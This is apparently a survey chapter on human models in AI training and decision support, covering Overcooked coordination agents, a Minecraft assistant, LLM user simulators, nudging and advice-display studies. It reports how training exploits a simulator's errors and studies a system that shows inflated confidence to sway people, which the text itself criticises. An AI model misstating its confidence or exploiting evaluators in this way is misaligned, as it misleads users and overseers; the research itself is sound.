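The planners in self-driving cars consult a choice model before every move. A designer can also use the model in advance, by letting the machine practise with it until the machine has a policy it can follow without further planning. The procedure is a loop:

1. Researchers record people doing the task and fit a model to the recordings.
2. They put the model into a simulated environment, where it chooses the person's actions.
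3. A reinforcement learning program plays many episodes there and adjusts the machine's policy to raise its score. If training fully succeeds, the policy is the best response to the model.
4. New people work with the trained machine. If the results disappoint, the researchers improve the model and start again.

J(π, m) is the average score of policy π with partner m. Designers train π to maximise J(π, model), but they care about J(π, real people). A more accurate model should bring the two scores closer. Whether it also produces a policy that works better with real people is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from a cooking game.

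### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues based their game on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or uses whatever is in front of them. The game has five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily collide and another where neither can make soup alone.

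The researchers recorded people playing in pairs and discarded very poor games, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They used half the recordings to fit the human model for training and the other half to fit a "proxy human" for testing. Both models are behaviour clones, networks that learn to predict a player's next action from 64 features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. With so little data, the clones sometimes repeated one useless action endlessly, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

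They then paired several kinds of agent with the proxy human. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, or within a population of similar agents, scored very well with each other but struggled to match a plain clone when paired with the proxy human. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner did much better, though not as well as one that had trained with the proxy human itself. The gap between these two agents shows how much the clone's errors lowered the score.

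The clone's errors were much more harmful to planners. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner with an exact model of the proxy human did well. A planner that used the clone instead got stuck in loops and did worse than one that assumed the partner would follow the best joint plan. Carroll and colleagues had made the simulated people deterministic to save computation, which helps explain the loops. If the planner waits for a partner to step aside and the partner stays put, the situation is unchanged at the next step, so the planner replans with the same wrong prediction and waits again. A planner that relied less on its model after each wrong prediction, like the drone of Fisac and colleagues, might eventually try something else.

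In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the rest. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it did worse in some kitchens because the clone was a poor model of how people play there.

The agents trained with copies of themselves had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually went round in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller in games with people than in simulation. The clone cannot learn during a game, so an agent trained with it is never trained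 with a partner who adapts.

Carroll and colleagues could not rule out another explanation for their result, though they thought it unlikely. The clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so it may have helped by exposing its partner to a wider range of situations rather than by resembling a person.

### Varied partners instead of human data

If training partners mainly need to be varied, researchers can create them without recording anyone. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. The agents started from different random settings, so they could settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as its final version, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to score well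 on average with all 96 partners. The researchers call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

The new agent did much better when its training pool included beginners. It and a proxy human delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with the finished versions. With a partner that acted at random, the pair delivered 8.6 soups when the pool had included beginners and 1.0 when it had not. One reason may be that people stand still much more than fully trained agents do, so an agent needs practice with partners who often do nothing.

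Real people scored more with this agent than with one trained on a behaviour clone, and they preferred playing with it. However, Strouse and colleagues fitted the clone to only half of five recorded games per kitchen. Their result shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a crude human model, but human data may still be useful. The pool of partners is also a choice model, which initially assumes that the partner is equally likely to be any of 96 players. It covers a wide range of behaviour, but nobody has fitted it to people.

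The pool can also leave out entire kinds of behaviour, because every agent in it learns to maximise the game's score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are far away. All the partners in the pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions and ruined it.

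Their remedy was to give some of the partners hidden preferences:

hidden reward = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here each n counts how often some event happens, such as picking up a tomato, and the weights w are random. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will cook tomato soup even though it takes longer. Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicate partners and filled half of the final pool of 36 with partners that pursue the ordinary score.

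An agent trained with this pool scored 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, while three agents trained with ordinary varied pools scored between 16 and 23. With real people in the same kitchen, the first agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.4 times per game, which the others never did. In the three kitchens that had only onions, it outscored the others with real people only in the most complex one. A researcher must choose the list of events, so the method needs a small theory of what people might care about.

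*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human data with artificial partners in two kitchens. In the new kitchen, which offered both onion and tomato soup, the agent trained with a plain behaviour clone did better with real people than agents from three methods that use only artificial partners. One of those methods had never discovered tomato soup.

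Combining artificial and human games worked best. Liang and colleagues trained a network to summarise a player's style in each game as a short list of numbers, and to generate actions from such a list. New lists produce new partners, including mixtures of the recorded ones. The researchers trained the network on many artificial games to provide variety, then used the few human games to adjust it and to focus on styles around the human average. When playing with real people, an agent that had practised with these partners scored 60 per cent more than one trained with the best existing method in one kitchen and 43 per cent more in the other.

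Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might reduce the need for human data, because habits that work everywhere are more like people's own. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the kitchens. They tested their agent with real people in two kitchens it had never seen, and it scored significantly higher than all its rivals, even though most of them had trained in those kitchens.

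During training, the agent also had to predict the next state of the game. This requires some prediction of the partner's move, so the agent learns a forward model of its own. It predicted real people's movements better than chance. In one situation, it put an onion into the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but if the partner was a beginner, it went to finish the soup in the other pot to make sure at least one soup got cooked.

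| Study | People tested | Practice partners of the best agent | Did it beat an agent trained with a human clone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Behaviour clone | It was that agent |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Artificial, with varied habits and skill | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | Artificial, some with hidden preferences | Not tested with people |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Artificial, adjusted with human data | Yes |
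| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Artificial, in varied kitchens | Not tested with people |

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results from varied, imperfect partners in a study with 40 people, although its agents generally scored lower with people than with other programs. Training without human data has clearly improved, but Zhang and colleagues did not include an agent trained with human data, so it is unclear which approach works better as of late 2026. Everyone in Overcooked knows what counts as success, whereas an assistant usually has to work out what the person wants. Partners that pursue random goals are much less useful when there are too many possible goals to sample.

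### Helping to build an unknown house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant of this kind in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it doesn't see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both gain a point for every correct action and lose a point for every incorrect one.

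The researchers first trained an assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method. An untrained assistant usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learned to do almost nothing. Even after some improvements to the method, the assistant built only 7 per cent of the house. Their new method, AssistanceZero, raised this to 27 per cent. It trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible futures. Both methods used the same simulated person, so the difference came entirely from the learning method.

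They then compared eight human models. Two of them, PPO and AlphaZero (named after their training methods), learned to build as efficiently as possible and used no human data. Three were behaviour clones fitted to recordings of five people, who played 18 sessions in all. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One clone learned from the solo sessions, one from the sessions with a helper and one from both. The other three models used a method called piKL, which combines a clone with a search for good actions. In its simplest form, the rule is

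P(a) ∝ P_clone(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the value that the search assigns to action a. If beta is zero, the model is a pure clone, and if the clone treats all actions as equally likely, the formula becomes the softmax rule. Suppose the clone gives a probability of 0.7 to pausing and 0.3 to placing a block, and that placing the block is worth one point more. With a beta of 1, the probability of placing it rises to 54 per cent.

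The prediction error in the table is the negative log-likelihood of people's actions when they played with an assistant. The last column shows how much of the house each model had built after ten minutes alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.15 | 30% |
| Clone, sessions with a helper | 2.06 | 40% |
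| Clone, all sessions | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, sessions with a helper | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders were much faster than humans and predicted people's actions very badly. The clones predicted the next action best, but their small errors added up and they built at about half the human pace. In the piKL models, search corrects these accumulated errors because it gives a low value to actions that don't advance the build, even if the clone assigns them a high probability. The piKL models predicted the next action slightly less accurately than the clones but built at nearly the human pace.

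Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Overall, the piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, even though the clones were better at predicting the next action. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) applies a related idea to Overcooked. It gives the human model a prior towards optimal play so that the model needs less data, but tests this approach on data from simulated people.

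In the final test, real people built the same house several times: alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate that helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

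This is good evidence that the whole loop works when the goal is unknown. But people interacted only with the assistant trained with the piKL model fitted to all the sessions, so the evidence that this model was the best choice comes entirely from simulation.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the human model matters. They trained copies of one small language model as chat assistants, changing only the user simulator from copy to copy. After every simulated conversation, two other language models scored the assistant's replies, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

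Three of the simulators were general-purpose language models playing a user. The simplest received only a goal and some instructions. Another started from a real user's opening message, and the third played random characters, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same language model fine-tuned on what real users had written in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

In one study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply in each of at least five rounds. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent with the role-player-trained one. This is the clearest evidence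 so far that a better human model can produce a better assistant for real people, although the gain is modest.

The other role-players appeared only in automatic tests. The first result in the table is how often an assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real conversations. The other two are average scores out of 100 in new simulated conversations. None of the assistants had trained with the simulator in the last column, which Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on a separate set of conversations.

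| Simulator used in training | Wins on WildBench | Score with simplest role-player | Score with new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with random characters | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

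All the trained assistants look equally good when tested with the simplest role-player, but they are almost ten points apart when tested with the new fine-tuned simulator. A company that tested its assistant only with the simulator it had trained on would not notice this difference.

Larger simulators helped only if they had learned from real users. When a newer model played the random characters, increasing its size from 14 to 32 billion weights raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench only from 60 to 63 per cent, no clear improvement on the 61 per cent in the table. A more capable role-player may write more fluently without behaving more like a user. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 68 per cent at both 7 and 14 billion weights to 75 per cent at 32 billion. The larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages better.

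The fine-tuned simulator has an advantage on WildBench because the benchmark's tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data. The main result does not depend on that advantage, since the participants in the user study were new. The benefit of realism varies with the task. The assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator and with the simplest role-player differed most on creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points in the share of requirements they met. They did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on following the user.

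In Jiang and colleagues' driving experiments, more realistic training partners were not consistently better, perhaps because lifelike traffic gives a car less practice with difficult situations. In the chat experiments, the realistic simulator was also the harder one for the assistant to work with, because real users withhold information and write ambiguously.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

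The score an assistant earns in simulation can be written as

simulated score = true score + simulator's error

Training selects the policy with the highest simulated score, so it favours policies whose scores the simulator greatly overestimates. Suppose 100 policies all have a true score of 50, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score will be about 62.5 on average. With 10,000 such policies, it will be about 69, so a longer search makes the problem worse. Simulating more conversations for each policy averages out luck, but doesn't correct errors in how the simulated person behaves.

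In real training, policies differ in quality, so some of the gain is usually genuine. But the assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20 points with that simulator, and people still showed no preference for it. A role-player's messages are orderly and cooperative, so the assistant learns replies that only have to work with such messages. Each reply then affects what the user writes next. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, an assistant trained with a role-player scored further behind as the conversation went on. The same thing can happen in Overcooked, where the trained agent in one kitchen left most of the hard work to the simulated human.

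Testing an assistant with a simulator it has not trained on will reveal some but not all of this. The assistant that people liked no better than the untrained one still scored 12 points higher with the new fine-tuned simulator. Some of that gain may reflect the scoring preferences of the two language models that awarded the points, since they also awarded points during training. Tests with other simulators therefore seem better for ranking assistants than for estimating how much people will benefit. Liang and colleagues did not use a proxy human to score agents that had trained with a human clone, because such agents can easily exploit this kind of test.

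Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Refit the model.** After some training, researchers record people working with the current version of the machine and add these recordings to the data. This shows how people behave in the situations that the machine now creates, but it requires new participants each time.
- **Keep simulations short.** A simulated conversation can start in the middle of a real one and run for only a few messages, so errors have less time to build up. The assistant then gets less practice at planning a long conversation.
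- **Penalise disagreement.** Suppose one policy scores 90 and 60 with two simulators and another scores 74 and 72. The first has the higher average, 75 against 73. If training subtracts half the gap between the simulators, the scores become 60 and 72, and the second policy wins. This doesn't help if both simulators make the same mistake.
- **Add structure.** In the Minecraft experiments, the search kept the simulated person moving towards a goal in situations where the clone alone would have drifted.

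Carroll and colleagues suggested the first of these in 2019. Suh and colleagues list the first two as future work, along with simulators that allow for their own uncertainty. Their experiments do not show how much each would help.

### Learning to ask questions

A simulator can be wrong about people and still be good enough for training if it gets the relevant part right. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details that users leave out when they request an image. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details in each and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user, a language model, had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

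The trained assistant recovered 78 per cent of the hidden details when the simulated user answered every question, up from 28 per cent before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered only 14 per cent, about the same as before training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

Real users lose patience, so the researchers also trained an assistant with users who could stop at any time. The probability that such a user answers at most b questions out of a possible B is

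P(patience ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

Training with impatient simulated users seems more realistic, but it did not produce a better assistant. Even with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with patient ones recovered 69 per cent of the details, compared with 66 per cent for the assistant trained with impatient ones.

Pranav M R and colleagues therefore tested the assistant trained with patient simulated users on real people. In 456 rounds, 76 people looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant's questions improved the final image's similarity to the photograph almost twice as much as the untrained assistant's did. Because this comparison is with an untrained assistant, it does not show whether a more lifelike simulated user would have produced a larger gain.

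People also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, an average of 2.81 per round compared with 4.90. The formula for impatience could not have predicted this, because with a limit of 15 questions it implies an average of about 9.5 answers, whatever the assistant asks. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which happens sooner if the questions are good. But the trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, so people may have stopped because each one took more effort. The rounds were shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534, although people read and wrote more words.

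The simulated user was accurate about what was in the picture, which let the assistant learn what questions are worth asking, but it was wrong about when people stop. An assistant that had to decide for itself when to stop asking would depend much more on that part of the model. When the trained assistants made this decision in simulation, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The researchers propose a simulated user whose patience depends on how much important information is still missing.

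## Choosing options, hints and advice by predicted response

A program that recommends a treatment or arranges a page of search results leaves the decision to a person. All it controls is what the person sees, which might be a list of options, a hint or a piece of advice. Write d for a display, h for a choice the person might make, and U(h) for how good that choice is. The planner picks

d* = argmax Σ_h P(h | s, d) × U(h), over all displays d

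The system computes a best response, as in the earlier sections, but it chooses a display instead of a steering plan. A softmax rule whose only inputs are payoffs and probabilities can't help it choose a default savings plan, because the rule makes the same prediction whichever plan is the default.

### Optimal nudging

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any option. A well-known example is to enrol employees in a savings plan automatically and let them opt out. Designers have mostly found nudges by intuition followed by trial and error. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, proposed letting a computer find them:

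1. Describe the decision as a series of possible thoughts or looks, each with a cost, and assume that the person is resource-rational.
2. List the displays the system could use and how each one changes those costs.
3. Set a goal, such as the value of the option chosen minus the effort spent choosing it.
4. Simulate the person under each display and use the display with the best result.

Suppose a person can see that option A is worth 80 points, but the values of B and C are hidden. She expects a hidden value to be around 75, with a standard deviation of 36, and she loses 15 points each time she reveals one. Before that deduction, revealing a value gains her about 12 points on average, because it might be higher than A's, so she takes A without looking. The system knows that B is worth 120 points and C is worth 40, and it can reduce the deduction for revealing one of them by 5 points.

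| Display | What the simulated person does | Points after costs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Takes A | 80 |
| Cheaper look at B | Sees 120 and takes B | 110 |
| Cheaper look at C | Sees 40 and takes A | 70 |

The system therefore makes B cheaper to inspect. Doing the same for C would be worse than doing nothing.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on 150 people recruited online. Each problem offered six gambles with three possible payoffs each, and people could pay one point per click to uncover hidden payoffs. Uncovering everything would have cost 36 points on average. The system cut the cost of clicking by up to 6 points per problem, either on the clicks where the model predicted the most benefit or on clicks chosen at random. To save computation, the simulated person chose each click as if it were the last before choosing a gamble.

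| Average per problem | Random reductions | Optimal reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Cost of clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net points | 81.55 | 89.66 |

Almost all of the gain came from better choices. However, the system had access to every hidden payoff, so it could have recommended the best gamble. The experiment shows that the model can predict which payoffs it would help to make easier to inspect, but not that a nudge is better than a recommendation. A nudge might work better when the system has the facts about the options but not the person's preferences. A housing site, for instance, has data on each flat's rent and distance from the station but not on how a particular tenant weighs them.

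In this task, participants saw a price for each click, which represented the effort of thinking. Outside the laboratory, a designer would have to infer that effort from behaviour. Callaway and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out what people infer from a nudge. For example, an employee may keep the default savings plan because she thinks her employer recommends it, rather than because comparing plans is tiring.

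### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

The same three researchers extended the method in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). They showed that the model accounts for the known effects of defaults, suggestions and highlighted information, then used it to build new displays. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports the human results. People chose a certain basket of prizes 51 per cent of the time when it was an ordinary option and 88 per cent when it was the default. Their average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points because the default was usually a good basket. When the system suggested a basket at random, 35 per cent of people accepted an early suggestion and 25 per cent a late one, and earnings hardly changed.

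In another experiment, people saw six of the hidden values for free, three of which were always random. People earned 163 points when the other three were also random, 170 when they were the most extreme values, and 175 when the model chose them. Showing the most extreme values, which needs no simulation, therefore achieved 7 of the 12 points gained by using the model.

Cherep and colleagues then gave these tasks to fourteen language models. GPT-4o accepted every default. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people, but GPT-5 accepted 99 per cent of defaults when set to minimal reasoning. A designer who tests displays on simulated users could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of a default, and the size of the error depends on how much reasoning the model is set to do.

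### Whether people react to advice, and how far they move

People can ignore advice altogether, so a model of advice-taking has to predict when they will. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions with two possible answers. People responded by placing a pointer on a scale between the two answers, closer to one end the surer they were. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move their pointer. The tasks were to judge the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income from census details.

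People left their answer unchanged about half the time. The researchers therefore modelled the response in two stages:

1. **Activation.** Does the person change her answer at all?
2. **Integration.** If she does, in which direction and how far does she move it?

A small neural network predicts each stage from the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with that answer, and details such as age. For new participants, the second network explained 73 per cent of the variance in how much people changed their answers. The model predicts the largest changes when confident advice contradicts the first answer.

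The researchers then used this model to choose what confidence to display. If the system's true confidence in its recommended answer is c, let A = ln(c / (1 − c)). The display shows

1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α at 1 and β at 0, the display shows the true confidence. With both at 1, a true confidence of 60 per cent appears as 80 per cent and one of 90 per cent as 96 per cent, while the recommended answer stays the same. A computer used the model of the person to search for the α and β predicted to give the best final answers. The β it found was large, so even low-confidence advice looked fairly confident.

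A simplified case shows how exaggerating the confidence of advice can help. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a person feels 80 per cent sure but is right only 64 per cent of the time. The advice has a confidence of 85 per cent and is right 85 per cent of the time. She follows advice only if its displayed confidence exceeds hers by more than 10 points. She therefore ignores the advice if the true figure of 85 per cent is displayed but follows it if the display shows 91 per cent, which raises her accuracy from 64 to 85 per cent.

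In the test with new participants, 50 Americans per task saw either the true or the modified confidence. The modified confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. With 50 British participants per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

These tasks favoured exaggeration because the advice was better than people's own judgement and they relied on it too little. In the data used to build the model, people judging paintings were right 64 per cent of the time on their own and 76 per cent after seeing the advice. The advice alone was right 90 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. It was presented as coming from an AI but was the average answer of earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who may know things that the system doesn't.

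### The objection that the display is untrue

A system that shows 80 per cent when its confidence is 60 per cent gives people false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead, but say they are not proposing it for practical use. They want to show that the best advice for a person may differ from the system's best estimate.

They also partly defend altering the number by treating it as a nudge. Few people have a good sense of what a confidence of 70 per cent implies, so they may form a more accurate belief from a distorted number than from the true one.

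This defence is reasonable for the average participant but not for someone who already uses probabilities well. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 per cent of certain cases and the system in 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right with a probability of

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

She should keep her diagnosis. But if the display shows 80 per cent and she believes it, the same calculation gives 0.37, so she switches to an answer that is right only 39 per cent of the time. The same α and β apply to everybody, so the values that help people who misinterpret the numbers lead those who interpret them correctly to make worse decisions.

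A model of each person's responses would avoid this, and Vodrahalli and colleagues say that practical use would require a much more accurate one. Even then, the displayed confidence would be false. A designer could instead use the choice model to search among true displays, such as "advice like this was right in 85 of the last 100 cases". The experiment did not compare the exaggerated confidence with such a display. It also gave people no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated.

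### Different forms of assistance

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) modelled three forms of AI assistance in one framework. Participants judged from six facts, such as age and blood glucose, whether a patient had diabetes. One group saw the system's recommendation and confidence immediately, another saw the recommendation only after giving their own answer, and a third saw no recommendation but had the two most influential facts highlighted.

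The framework starts with a model of how people decide alone. Each fact x_i has a weight w_i, and the person answers "diabetes" if the weighted sum is above zero. Assistance then changes the weights. If the system immediately recommends "diabetes" with confidence c, the sum becomes

Σ_i (w_i + cδ_i) × x_i

and if it recommends "no diabetes", the model subtracts cδ_i instead. The numbers δ_i describe how the person reacts to the system, and negative ones describe someone who distrusts it.

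For example, suppose two facts have values of 0.8 and 0.5, and the person's weights are −1 and 0.6. The sum is −0.5, so she would answer "no diabetes". If both δ's are 0.5, a recommendation of "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.45 to each weight. This raises the sum to about 0.09 and changes her answer to "diabetes". With a confidence of 0.6, the sum rises only to −0.11, so she still answers "no diabetes".

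For delayed recommendations, the model has separate values of δ for advice that confirms the first answer and advice that contradicts it. For highlighting, a single number sets how much more attention the person gives to the highlighted facts.

Li and colleagues fitted the δ's to half of each participant's decisions and predicted the rest. Of the 202 participants, 53 worked without assistance and provided the starting weights. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

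| Form of assistance | Li and colleagues' model | Best rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 0.435 | 0.522 |
| Delayed recommendation | 0.413 | 0.446 |
| Highlighted facts only | 0.563 | 0.549 |

The model predicted people's reactions to recommendations better than standard learning programs did, but it was no better at predicting their reactions to highlighting. It needs only a few decisions to learn how one person reacts because it already includes a general account of how people judge the patients, which the standard programs lack.

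Participants who did best on a short test of reflective thinking responded more strongly than others to immediate recommendations, and to delayed ones that confirmed their own answer. Highlighting influenced intuitive thinkers more than moderately reflective ones. A system could in principle use such differences to choose the form of assistance for each user. Li and colleagues used the model only to predict decisions, so nobody yet knows whether decisions would improve if the model chose the assistance.

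### When more informative advice makes people worse

A rational person can always ignore advice, so it can't make her decisions worse on average. Real people can misuse it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, proved that for common measures of error, including squared error,

improvement from assistance = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

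The value is how much the advice would reduce a perfectly rational person's error, given what she already knows. The penalty is the average distance between the real person's decision and the one a perfectly rational person would make with the same information.

Combining two sources can add a lot even when neither is much use alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. After one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent. If the other also flags the patient, using independent evidence, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

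If they work from the same evidence, the second flag adds little, but people tend to treat it as independent confirmation. This mistake is called correlation neglect. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a person estimates an unknown quantity Y, such as the size of a tumour, from her own evidence H and the advice A. The precisions of her starting belief, her evidence and the advice are τ₀, τ_H and τ_A. If the starting belief is centred on zero, a person with correlation neglect estimates

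(τ_H H + τ_A A) / (τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)

This would be correct if the errors in H and A were independent. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the advice's evidence that the person already has. The advice then adds only

new precision = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

In this example, the starting precision is 1, the person's own evidence has a precision of 4, and the overlap is 0.8. Without advice, her average squared error is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.200. The table shows what happens as the advice improves.

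| Precision of the advice | Value of new information | Penalty | Person's error with advice | Error of the advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0091 | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.0130 | 0.211 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.0333 | 0.0133 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

Doubling the precision of the advice from 0.5 to 1 makes it more valuable to a rational person but more harmful to this one. She already has four fifths of the evidence behind the advice, and she counts that part twice. At a precision of 1, this makes her too sure of the evidence, so she gives her starting belief a weight of 17 per cent instead of the correct 20. At a precision of 3, the advice neither helps nor harms her. At 5 it helps, but the system would do better without her.

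Amin and colleagues find that even weak advice helps when there is less overlap, but that with more overlap, advice is never the best arrangement and the best decision-maker changes directly from the person alone to the system alone. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as systems improve, provided the systems keep drawing on the same sources. These results are all theoretical, although the paper cites an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions.

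The decomposition also shows that a miscalibrated display can reduce or increase the penalty but leaves the value of the information unchanged. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants gave the advice too little weight, so an exaggerated display reduced their penalty. The person in the table gives the advice too much weight and needs an understated display. If the display gives the advice's precision as 0.24 instead of 1, her error falls from 0.211 to 0.198, almost the same as a rational person's. Telling her which evidence the system used could have the same effect without a false number, if she knows how to correct for the overlap.

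### When the planner is wrong about the person

A system can also choose displays that help people decide better later. Hertwig and Grune-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which aim to change behaviour, from boosts, which aim to build people's competence. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) studies a planner that must balance the two. The planner chooses which of each patient's test results a doctor sees. She fills in the missing results from the ones she sees, then combines them all using her beliefs about how much each test matters. She improves her belief about a test only by seeing its results.

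If the planner always shows the most useful test, she never learns what the others mean, though she still relies on her guesses about them. Guan and colleagues prove that the best plan varies the tests at first and then settles on a fixed set. In their simplest case, she sees one of two equally important tests per patient. If each viewing divides the error in her belief by 1.1 and each patient counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the planner should alternate between the tests whenever their correlation is above 0.23.

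The planner needs to know what the doctor believes at the start, how fast she learns and how she fills in missing results. It also needs the correlation between the tests to score its plans. Guan and colleagues made these assumptions wrong one at a time and measured how well the resulting plan worked. With an error of 10 per cent in any of them, the plan kept at least 98.4 per cent of its performance on average. Larger errors had very different effects:

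| Assumption that was wrong by 50 per cent | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| How fast the doctor learns | 1.5% |
| Correlation used to score the plans | 9.4% |
| How she fills in missing results | 19.0% |

A designer with a limited budget for studying users should therefore find out how they deal with missing information before measuring how fast they learn, at least in a problem like this one. The experiment used a single problem with two medical tests and no real people. It also varied only the numbers in the planner's model, so the form of the model still matched how the simulated doctor learned and reasoned. The wrong kind of model can do much more harm. A planner that modelled the person in the previous example as rational would predict that more informative advice always helps her, and would show her advice that leaves her worse off.

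*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid needing a precise model of the person. The system can either decide alone or ask a person and show them the advice in a particular way. The method learns to predict the final result of each of these actions from records of people working with a system. The predictions only have to give the right average loss for the policies being compared, so they can be wrong about individual responses.

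Suppose the predicted error is 0.20 if the system decides alone, 0.15 if a doctor decides after seeing its prediction, and 0.12 if she decides without seeing it. If using her time adds a penalty of 0.05, the totals are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.17, so the system should defer to her and hide its prediction. If the penalty is 0.10, the system should decide alone. It can use the same predicted errors in both cases without retraining.

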